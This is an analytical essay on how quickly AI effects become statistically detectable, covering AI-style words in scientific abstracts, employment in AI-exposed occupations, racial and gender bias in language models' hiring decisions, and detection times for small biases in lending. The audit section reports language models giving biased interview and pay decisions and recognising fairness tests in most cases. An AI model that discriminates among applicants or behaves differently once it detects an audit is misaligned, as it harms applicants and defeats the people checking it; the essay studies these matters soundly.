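*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives yearly word frequencies for abstracts in MDPI journals. The word "underscores" appeared in 0.1% of abstracts in 2021 and 2022, 0.4% in 2023, and 1.9% in 2024 and 2025. With about 240,000 abstracts a year, 0.1% is 240 abstracts, and chance typically moves that count by about 15. The 2023 increase was about 720 abstracts, so one year of data was enough to detect it (arithmetic).

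Rare words have little noise in absolute terms, because the variance, p(1 − p), is close to zero when p, the share of abstracts containing the word, is close to zero. To detect a rise of one percentage point with 80% power, an analyst needs about 930 abstracts per year if the word starts at 0.1%, but about 35,000 if it starts at 33% (arithmetic). The earlier finding that rare outcomes are harder to study applies to proportional changes, such as a 10% increase. A language model uses a word at its own rate, however rarely people used it before, so the proportional change can be enormous.

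Suppose 4% of abstracts edited by a model contain "underscores". If authors used the model for 1% of abstracts, the word's overall share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%. In 240,000 abstracts, that is 94 more abstracts containing the word, or about four standard errors of the difference between two years (arithmetic). Researchers could therefore detect even very limited use of language models within a year by counting words, provided the word's share had been stable beforehand.

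Time of emergence also requires a signal to stay above the noise, and the frequency of a single word is a poor test of whether it has. "Crucial" rose from 3.5% of MDPI abstracts in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025. Someone who tracked only that word would have concluded that authors were using language models less, but some authors now avoid words that readers associate with AI, and newer models may prefer different words.

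### Later counts

Later studies found much wider use. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied Kobak and colleagues' method to another field and estimated that language models had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

Kobak's group then revised the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers, projected each word's expected share from 2018 to 2022 data, and corrected for abstracts that would have contained a word anyway. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. A model could only add the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the 17-point excess implies that at least 17/67, or about 25%, of abstracts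 were written with a model's help.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied this correction to large sets of words and estimated that authors had used language models in 31% of abstracts in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the estimates were 52%, 77% and 89%. The estimate for abstracts in 2023 was 9%, with a standard error of 2 points, so the effect was already more than four standard errors from zero in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

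These later figures are estimates, not lower bounds, because they depend on the assumption that nearly every text edited by a model contains at least one word from the set. In simulations with realistic word frequencies, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true share. The method still depends on projecting human writing forward from 2022, which becomes less reliable every year. Surveys give some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

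The use of language models emerged quickly. The counts of style words would look the same if a model also made authors slightly more favourable to one kind of treatment.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Employment records have no marker of AI's effects like the word "delves" in written text. A worker who loses a job to AI looks the same in the statistics as one who loses it in a downturn, so researchers compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI.

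Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured exposure by combining ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up with records of which tasks people use Claude for at work. They gave fully automated uses twice the weight of uses in which the model assists a person. They then used the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of American households, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no measured exposure.

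Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the group most exposed to AI had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but not significantly. Massenkoff and McCrory put the detection limit at roughly 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the most exposed group was about 3%, so it would have to rise by about a third relative to the unexposed group before this comparison could reliably show the increase.

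They did find a possible effect on young people. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 start jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. They describe this as just barely statistically significant, which implies a 95% interval from roughly no decline to a 28% decline. If the true decline were 7%, a test this noisy would detect it only about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true size. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

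Both economists work for Anthropic, which sells the model whose effects they were measuring. Its customers' use of Claude also helps determine which jobs count as exposed. These are reasons to look for independent confirmation, though the unemployment figures are public and others have analysed them. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses the same survey with a different measure of exposure. In the brief's data, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth.

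The newest studies of unemployment disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, reasoning that AI use at work might only then have become common enough to have a visible effect. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster.

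### Young workers in payroll records

The CPS has few respondents of any one age in any one occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026.

The researchers found no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% after November 2022 in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by 10% in the others. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, the shortfall had been 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs.

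A gap of this size could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. A shortfall of 21% of the original number of these exposed young workers therefore works out to at most about 1.2% of total employment. The gap might not show up in unemployment by occupation either, because many first-time job seekers have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

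The effective sample is also much smaller than the millions of workers in the data, because all workers in an occupation share the same exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared about 600 occupations, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. That is five standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference may not be due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are not estimates of a causal effect.

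The ADP sample is not representative of the economy, because it includes too many large firms and exposed occupations. By design, it also leaves out firms that started or closed during the period, so it would miss any young people who moved to start-ups. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly Census Bureau survey, shows a 2.2-point gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration.

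### Trends that began before ChatGPT

A gap that was already opening before November 2022 can't be due entirely to ChatGPT. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records from US states to estimate the probability that a worker in each occupation claims benefits. Exposed occupations usually have a lower risk, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

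Frank and colleagues think rising interest rates could be one reason. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and the change in exposed occupations followed the rate closely. In a statistical model without interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release appears to have a large effect on exposed occupations. That effect is no longer significant once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. But the data contain only one steep rise in rates, which overlaps with the spread of AI, so the model can't easily separate their effects. Other possible reasons include the end of a hiring boom in technology firms and a tax change that made software development more expensive from 2022.

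Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation another way, by controlling for how strongly each occupation had responded to rate changes before 2020. With this control, the gap for young workers barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The control may be a poor guide to 2022, because it mostly reflects goods-producing industries, while the exposed occupations are mainly office work.

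The payroll data also show an earlier trend. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. It was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped at the old level. Their argument is reasonable, but the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged about 5.4 points a year before November 2022 and 4.7 points a year after (arithmetic). Whatever started the decline in 2020 may have continued, or AI may have replaced a fading cause.

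Past variation explains much of why an AI effect is easier to detect in words than in jobs. Before the pandemic, no word had exceeded its expected share by more than 1 point in a year, so the 5.2-point excess for "potential" was plainly unusual. The employment gap had already moved by 13 points for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and the later fall of 17 points is only 1.3 times as large.

Patterns in the payroll data give some evidence of an AI effect. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and did not fall where they mainly use it for assistance. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce these patterns. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in an earlier version of their study, the decline became notable only in 2024, when AI was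 more capable and more firms were using it.

Frank and colleagues also describe an apparent effect that came from incomplete data. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to search for longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. But the records ended in December 2024, so the latest graduates were observed for less time than earlier ones. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, as in earlier years.

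The sources partly disagree because they cover different people and measure different quantities. The comparison also depends on whether changes are expressed in percentage points or as proportions. If unemployment rises from 3% to 3.77% in exposed occupations and from 6% to 6.85% in the others, the second rise is larger in percentage points but smaller as a proportion (14% versus 26%). This calculation assumes the 6% starting rate. The table shows what each source can and can't reveal.

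| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Monthly unemployment by previous occupation | Differences well below 1 point; graduates who have never had a job |
| American Community Survey | Yearly employment by age and occupation | Changes within a year; its population weights changed in 2024 |
| ADP payroll records | Monthly employment by age and occupation at the same firms | Jobs at new firms and at firms that don't use ADP |
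| Unemployment insurance records | Monthly claims by state, for 22 groups of occupations | People who can't or don't claim, including many new graduates |

### How to read a null result

A null result (no statistically significant effect) is informative only with its confidence interval. In the ACS data, the estimated shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations is 2.2 points, and the interval runs from a shortfall of 5.5 points to an advantage of 1.1 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but the interval excludes the 13.2-point gap found in the ADP data for the same period. It doesn't exclude a shortfall of 5 points, which would matter a great deal to the people affected.

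Even this interval is too narrow, because it accounts only for sampling error. In 2024, the Census Bureau changed how it weights respondents. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used unweighted counts instead, the gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, an increase of about one and a half standard errors (arithmetic).

Some null results rule out very little. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education, interest rates and remote work together, the gap in the payroll data fell from 17.9 to 8.0 points and was no longer significant. The standard error of 5.7 points implies an interval from a shortfall of 19 points to an advantage of 3, which includes both zero and the original estimate. This result doesn't show that education explains the gap. Exposed occupations employ so many more graduates that the data can't separate the effects of AI exposure and education well. Education may itself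 be one of the ways AI affects jobs, if AI mostly replaces knowledge that people learn in school.

Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment result rules out what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed group would double from 3% to 6%. A 3-point rise is well above their detection limit. But their comparison would miss an effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups, which could happen if people who lost exposed jobs took other jobs and left fewer for everyone else. The nearly equal rises in the SIEPR brief could mean that AI had no effect or that it affected both groups.

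A study with a detection limit of 1 point would also usually miss a real effect of 0.2 points. If the limit is 2.8 standard errors, an effect that small would produce a significant result only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. Detecting it reliably would take 25 times as much data. A quarter of the American workforce is roughly 40 million people, so an increase of 0.2 points in their unemployment rate would leave about 80,000 more of them unemployed.

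## How large a shift can a biased AI system cause in an overall outcome?

A biased system changes an overall outcome only through the decisions it touches, and only as far as the people making those decisions follow it. The size of the shift is the product of three factors:

shift in the total = bias per decision × share of decisions touched × pass-through

The bias per decision is how far the system's own answers lean. The share touched is the fraction of all decisions in which someone consults the system, and pass-through is the fraction of the bias that remains in the final decision.

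Suppose a system recommends approval 2 percentage points less often for one group of loan applicants, lenders consult it for 20% of applications, and half of the bias carries through to their decisions. The group's overall approval rate then falls by 2 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.2 points. These inputs are illustrative. If the group submits 10 million applications a year, it loses 20,000 approvals. But if the approval rate is normally 10%, detecting the 0.2-point drop by comparing two groups takes about 350,000 independent applications in each, roughly a hundred times as many as detecting a 2-point drop would take.

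Multiplying the three averages gives the correct shift only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half of the lenders who consult the system use a version with a 4-point bias and follow it completely, while the other half use an unbiased version and ignore it. The average bias is still 2 points and the average pass-through is still 50%, but the true shift is 0.4 points, twice what the formula gives.

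When the number of places is fixed, as with job interviews, a bias moves places from one group to another and leaves the overall selection rate unchanged. The bias changes the gap between the groups' selection rates, so a study has to measure that gap.

### The bias in a single decision

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measured this factor for 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

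GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.12 points more often. All 13 later models had gaps in the opposite direction, of 0.14 to 3.01 points. Nine of those gaps were statistically significant, and seven remained so after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

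The bias towards White names was found in only one old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how companies train models after the initial training, but they did not test this. A company that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which has a 0.61-point bias towards Black names, would have moved the gap by 2.7 points without changing its hiring policy.

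The bias can also depend on what the user asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models identical résumés with male and female names. Most of the models were more likely to hire the women but suggested lower pay for them. An audit of hiring alone would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the bias against them in pay.

### What the system replaces

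Human recruiters are biased too, so the change in an overall outcome depends on the difference between the system's bias and theirs. The best American evidence on recruiters' bias comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17.

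GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost identical to the published human gap of 2.1 points, although Gao and colleagues give the human gap as 1.6 points and conclude that the model's is larger. If GPT-3.5-turbo had taken over hiring from these employers, the gap would hardly have changed, and a comparison of hiring before and after would have shown no difference. The 13 later models lean towards Black names by 0.8 points on average, so switching to a typical one of them would move the gap by about 2.9 points (2.1 + 0.8).

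Percentage points are an imperfect way to compare the two, because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants and the employers contacted 24%. Kline and colleagues estimated that the odds of contact were about 12% lower for Black applicants than for White applicants. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the odds of approval were about 23% lower (calculated from the gap and the approval rate).

Human bias also varies between employers in a way that a shared model's bias may not. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants can partly avoid this kind of discrimination by applying elsewhere. If all 108 companies used the same model with the same instructions,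 applying elsewhere would help much less, and opposite biases would no longer cancel in the total.

### Why paired résumés reveal small gaps

Gao and colleagues could measure gaps of a percentage point or less because they compared two copies of each résumé, one with a White name and one with a Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both copies the same answer in 94% of pairs, and those pairs carry no information about the gap. It approved only the copy with the White name in 953 pairs and only the copy with the Black name in 443. The gap is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, or 510/24,024 = 2.12%.

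If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be like a fair coin flip. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √1,396, or about 37 pairs. Dividing by the total of 24,024 pairs gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.44 points. With 24,024 unrelated résumés in each group, the standard error would be 0.26 points and the minimum detectable effect 0.73. An unpaired audit would need nearly three times as many résumés to detect an effect of the same size.

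Some other models gain even more from pairing. The table shows four of the 14 models. A positive gap favours White names. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and approval rates.

| Model | Gap, in points | Minimum detectable effect, paired | Minimum detectable effect, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | +2.12 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta, 2024) | −3.01 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
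| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI, 2026) | −0.14 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it (Google, 2026) | −0.67 | 0.27 | 1.28 |

Gemma approved about half of all applicants, the rate at which the noise between unrelated résumés is largest, but changing the name altered its answer in only 547 pairs. An unpaired audit of the same size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting Gemma's 0.67-point gap.

Pairing removes the noise because the job and qualifications are the same for both copies of an application. A national hiring rate can't be paired this way, because each real applicant applies under one name. An audit can therefore measure the bias per decision to a fraction of a percentage point even when the shift it causes in the total can't be measured.

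### When the audit itself affects the result

Even a precise audit can mislead if the models' answers depend on how the questions are posed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five recent models. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. Each model rated every applicant profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

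After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. These results seem to conflict with Gao's, but only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, was in both studies. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao's audit. In the later audit it rated Black names 0.03 standard deviations higher, which was not quite significant.

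The two audits also covered different ranges of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for hiring and submitted each under 40 names to five models, which gave 600 yes-or-no decisions per racial group. With unrelated applications, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 8 points (arithmetic), but repeating the profiles lowered it to 0.47. That 0.47 applies to those 12 profiles. A name can only change a decision that is already close, so a set with few borderline applicants could show almost no gap even if the model is biased on borderline cases.

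The order of the list had an effect comparable to that of the names. Applicants listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 rank positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the two effects did not differ significantly. If an auditor always listed one group first, the position effect would look like bias in that group's favour. In real use, a list sorted by surname could give some applicants a systematic advantage that an audit of race or gender would not test for.

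Poorly balanced test materials can produce a much larger false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, one version appeared to make the models rate Black names 0.32 points lower than White ones, but the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of the wording to 0.01 points.

Models also recognise some audits. When four identical applications were shown together under names from different racial groups, the models always identified a fairness test when choosing from a list of possible purposes, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They ranked all four applicants equally every time. But they also gave equal ranks to identical applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. Because an equal ranking is the obvious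 answer to four copies of the same text, this kind of audit would find no bias in almost any model.

Applications submitted one at a time, as in Gao's study, are much harder to recognise as fairness tests. The models never described them that way in their own words. When given a list of options, they chose that description 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, but this question is unreliable because they also chose it for 74% of groups that contained no demographic comparison.

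Vohra and Ravikiran also tested how well their audit could detect bias by adding artificial biases of known size to the rankings. The audit estimated a bias of 0.50 as 0.48, 0.25 as 0.19, and 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the last estimate included zero. Their null result for rankings therefore does not rule out small biases, particularly in lending and patient sorting, where they had less data than for hiring. The evidence from both audits suggests assuming a racial bias per decision of anywhere from close to zero to about 3 points, and checking the particular model and instructions in use.

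### How much of the bias reaches the final decision

In most companies a person still reviews what the system recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far these reviewers follow biased recommendations. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States online, 528 of whom gave usable data, and asked them to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The recommendations came from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers set.

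Without recommendations, participants chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs 49.3% of the time. This rose to 90.4% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9.3% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the system's bias was more moderate, participants matched the system almost exactly.

These results suggest a pass-through close to 100%, but partly because of how the researchers counted. Everyone included in the analysis picked three of the four qualified candidates, and so chose at least one from each group. Even a participant who followed a completely biased system could create only a 50-point gap between the two groups' chances of selection, while the system's gap was 100 points. The table gives both measures for high-status jobs, compared with a system that favoured neither group. The pass-through figures are calculated from the published probabilities.

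| Recommendations favouring White candidates | Choices with a White majority | Pass-through, counting majorities | Pass-through, counting each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.4% | 83% | 42% |
| 74% | 75.0% | 111% | 55% |
| 26% | 25.0% | 101% | 50% |
| 0% | 9.3% | 79% | 40% |

Gao's gaps are measured across individual candidates, so the last column is the right one to combine with them. The figures in that column make the 50% in the opening illustration plausible for a task like this one. For low-status jobs, the results ranged more widely, from 31% to 58% (arithmetic).

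Several features of the experiment probably raised the pass-through. The candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation was an easy way to choose between them, and participants had only four minutes for each choice. Participants were also not professional recruiters, although neither hiring experience nor measured racial attitudes made a significant difference to how they responded. Even participants who rated the recommendations as low quality moved a long way towards them in some conditions.

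The biases in the experiment were also far larger than 2 points, so this evidence does not establish whether a small bias passes through at the same rate. The rate seems unlikely to be lower. People resisted the extreme bias slightly more than the moderate one, perhaps because it was easier to notice, and a 2-point bias would be impossible to notice in a handful of decisions. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue from the same experiment that requiring a human in the loop does not solve the problem.

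Evidence from the courts suggests that people do not always follow algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study it covers, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

Neither figure measures pass-through. A judge who follows a recommendation 70% of the time might have made most of the same decisions without it. People who change 7% of their predictions, on the other hand, may be changing a large share of those where the advice differed from their own view. For example, if the advice differed in 20% of cases, they followed it in 35% of those cases. The 20% is hypothetical, since the review does not report the actual share. Measuring pass-through requires knowing what people would have decided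 without the system, which is why the résumé experiment is more informative, even though it is artificial.

A low pass-through doesn't guarantee a fair outcome, because when people override a system, their own biases replace its bias. The review reports that judges' departures from algorithmic sentencing advice were related to the defendant's race and led to longer sentences for Black defendants.

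Human review can also reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters since 2023 have seen a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. The lists recruiters put together by hand were fairer to men and women than the AI's lists, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they were not correcting the lists by counting women.

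That comparison covers 58,765 real jobs, so it is more realistic than the experiment but less well controlled. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in, and the jobs where they used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. The Danish recruiters also had time to look for alternatives, viewing about 106 CVs per job on average, whereas the American participants had five candidates and no way to find others.

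Being contacted by a recruiter is also only one step towards a job. Of the 1.35 million candidates whom the Danish recruiters contacted, about 15% responded positively, and the company doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. Later steps can weaken or strengthen a bias, and a rejected applicant may find a similar job elsewhere. The pass-through into national employment could therefore be much lower than into a recruiter's list.

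### The share of decisions a system touches

Surveys of adoption rarely measure the proportion of applicants whose chances an AI system affects. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a Society for Human Resource Management figure that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. Kaya and Bogers cite a report that 99% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, use algorithms or AI to support hiring. Both figures count every organisation that uses such a tool, however few applicants it affects.

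The same survey answer about how common AI is among employers can correspond to very different shares of applications screened by AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of employers use AI in hiring. If they receive 60% of all applications and screen half of those with AI, then AI screens 30% of all applications. If they receive 15% and screen a tenth of those with AI, it screens 1.5%, a twentieth as many.

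Adoption figures also count very different tools as AI, including keyword filters, interview schedulers and language models that rank candidates. Only tools that share a bias push the total in the same direction. If half of the employers used a model with a 2-point bias and the other half used one with an equal and opposite bias, the average shift would be zero even at 100% adoption. Gao's results give some reason to doubt that biases would cancel this neatly today, since all 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo leaned in the same direction on race.

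Human involvement also varies. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Because no person reviews those rejections, the pass-through at the screening stage is 100%. An economy-wide average would have to combine these companies with others where a recruiter reads every application.

### The range of possible shifts

Because the factors multiply, uncertainty in each one adds to the uncertainty in the result. The table uses low, middle and high values. The high value for bias is close to the largest racial gap that Gao's group measured, but the shares and the low pass-through are assumptions.

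| Case | Bias per decision | Share touched | Pass-through | Shift in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 points | 5% | 10% | 0.0025 points |
| Middle | 2 points | 20% | 50% | 0.2 points |
| High | 3 points | 50% | 90% | 1.35 points |

The high case is 540 times the low one, but that comparison uses the extreme value of every factor at once. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven (on a log scale, the errors combine as √3 × ln 3). Around the middle case, that gives a range from 0.03 to 1.3 points.

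The low case changes one decision in 40,000, which no outcome statistic could plausibly reveal. The high case changes about one in 74, and a few thousand independent decisions in each group would be enough to detect it at a 10% approval rate. How long the middle case would go undetected depends on how noisy the data used to look for it are.

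## How long could a small AI-caused bias stay undetected?

A large lender that compares groups of its own applicants could detect a bias of one percentage point within three months, while a one-point shift in a national vote share could take more than a century to detect. Most of the difference comes from how large the bias is relative to the noise and how quickly independent observations arrive.

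### Waiting times for steps and ramps

The table gives the years of monthly data needed to detect a bias at the 5% level with 90% power. The first column gives the size of the bias relative to σ, the standard deviation of the monthly noise. A step reaches that size all at once, and a ramp grows by that amount every decade. The ramp figures come from Weatherhead and colleagues, except the one in the 0.2σ row, which is calculated with their formula. The step figures are simple calculations.

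| Size of the bias | Step, φ = 0 | Step, φ = 0.5 | Step, φ = 0.8 | Ramp, φ = 0.5 | Ramp, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.5σ | 3.6 | 11 | 33 | 23 | 33 |
| 0.2σ | 23 | 68 | 204 | 43 | 63 |
| 0.1σ | 91 | 272 | 817 | 69 | 99 |

Autocorrelation delays the detection of a step much more than the detection of a ramp. Raising φ from 0 to 0.8 makes a step take nine times as long to detect, but a ramp only about twice as long. High values of φ are common in environmental data. Weatherhead and colleagues found values between 0.41 and 0.79 at 13 stations that measure ozone near the ground. For the approval rates and other human outcomes below, φ = 0.5 is an assumption.

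The waits in the step columns are minimums, because they assume that the level before the bias is known exactly. A wait as long as 272 years means that nobody will find the bias in that series, because no economic series keeps the same noise for that long.

The middle case calculated earlier for a biased lending system was a 0.2-point fall in a group's national approval rate. If the monthly noise is 2 points, this shift is 0.1σ and takes 272 years to detect. If the noise is half a point, the shift is 0.4σ and takes 17 years. Both noise levels are assumed. The smaller one may be closer for American mortgages, because the denial rate for home-purchase applications stayed at about 7% from 2021 to 2025 (Richardson, 2026, *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*). But a rounded yearly figure hides monthly swings, and a single group's rate varies more than the overall rate.

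### A large lender with its own records

An investigator with access to one lender's records can compare two groups of applicants who faced the same policies in the same months. Suppose an AI system raises the denial rate for Black applicants by one point and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The calculation needs these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a month | 35,000 | About a twelfth of the 422,120 loans that UWM, one of the two largest US mortgage lenders, made in 2025 |
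| Denial rate without the bias | 7% | US home-purchase applications |
| Share of applicants who are Black | 8.9% | Share of US home-purchase loans in 2024 |
| Denial rate for Black applicants with the bias | 8% | Assumed |
| Correlation between decisions | None | Assumed |

The loan count is from American Banker's *Rocket leads UWM in 2025 HMDA loan count, trails in volume*, and the two percentages are from Richardson and the series his article belongs to. Counting loans instead of applications slightly overstates the wait, because it leaves out the lender's decisions to deny applications.

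If N is the total number of applications, the bias must span 3.3 standard errors of the difference between the two groups:

3.3² × [0.08 × 0.92/(0.089N) + 0.07 × 0.93/(0.911N)] = 0.01²

This gives N ≈ 98,000, or 2.8 months of applications (arithmetic). The smaller group contributes more than 90% of the variance, so extra White applicants would hardly shorten the time needed to detect the bias.

Real groups also have different denial rates before any AI system is in use, because their incomes and debts differ. The investigator therefore has to measure the change in the gap, which adds noise from the earlier data. With one year of earlier records, the time needed to detect the bias rises from 2.8 months to a little under four months.

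The gap can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Mortgage rates rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 7% in 2023, so repayments took a larger share of borrowers' income. Lenders cited too much debt relative to income in 35% of home-purchase denials in 2021 and 42% in 2025. A rise in rates could easily affect one group more than another. If such influences move the gap by half a point in a typical month, with φ = 0.5 (both assumed), the lender needs about 11 months to detect the one-point bias and 22 years to detect a bias of 0.2 points. Without these influences, detecting the 0.2-point bias would take about five years.

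The size of the lender matters just as much. A lender with 500 applications a month would need 16 years to collect 98,000. Kline, Rose and Walters found that large American companies contacted 24% of applicants. If a biased tool lowered that rate to 23% for half of an employer's applicants, the test would need about 78,000 applicants. An employer with 10,000 applicants a month would collect that many in about eight months (arithmetic).

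Outsiders have to wait longer than the lender to detect a bias. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published the 2025 mortgage records on 31 March 2026, so a bias that began in January 2025 would first have appeared in public data almost 15 months later. About 11% of the loans made in 2024 had no demographic data. If the data were missing at random, the wait would be only about an eighth longer. But if applicants of one group leave the demographic questions blank more often after a denial, the measured gap will be wrong by an amount that more data can't reduce.

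### Unemployment in exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic could detect a rise of roughly 1 percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed workers relative to unexposed ones, using about three years of data after ChatGPT's release. Detecting a rise of 0.2 points would take 25 times as much data, or about 75 years if only time adds data. They call the 1-point limit a ballpark figure, so the 75 years is also approximate.

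Waiting 75 years wouldn't be enough, because the 25-fold rule applies to the records before ChatGPT as well as those after it. The study's charts start in 2016, which gives about seven years of earlier data, and waiting can't add to them. If the noise is the same before and after, the detection limit falls from 1 point today and levels off at about 0.55 points. By the same arithmetic, detecting 0.2 points would take roughly a century of comparable records on each side. The earlier period also includes the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among workers with little exposure to AI, so the gap between the groups has already moved a lot for another reason.

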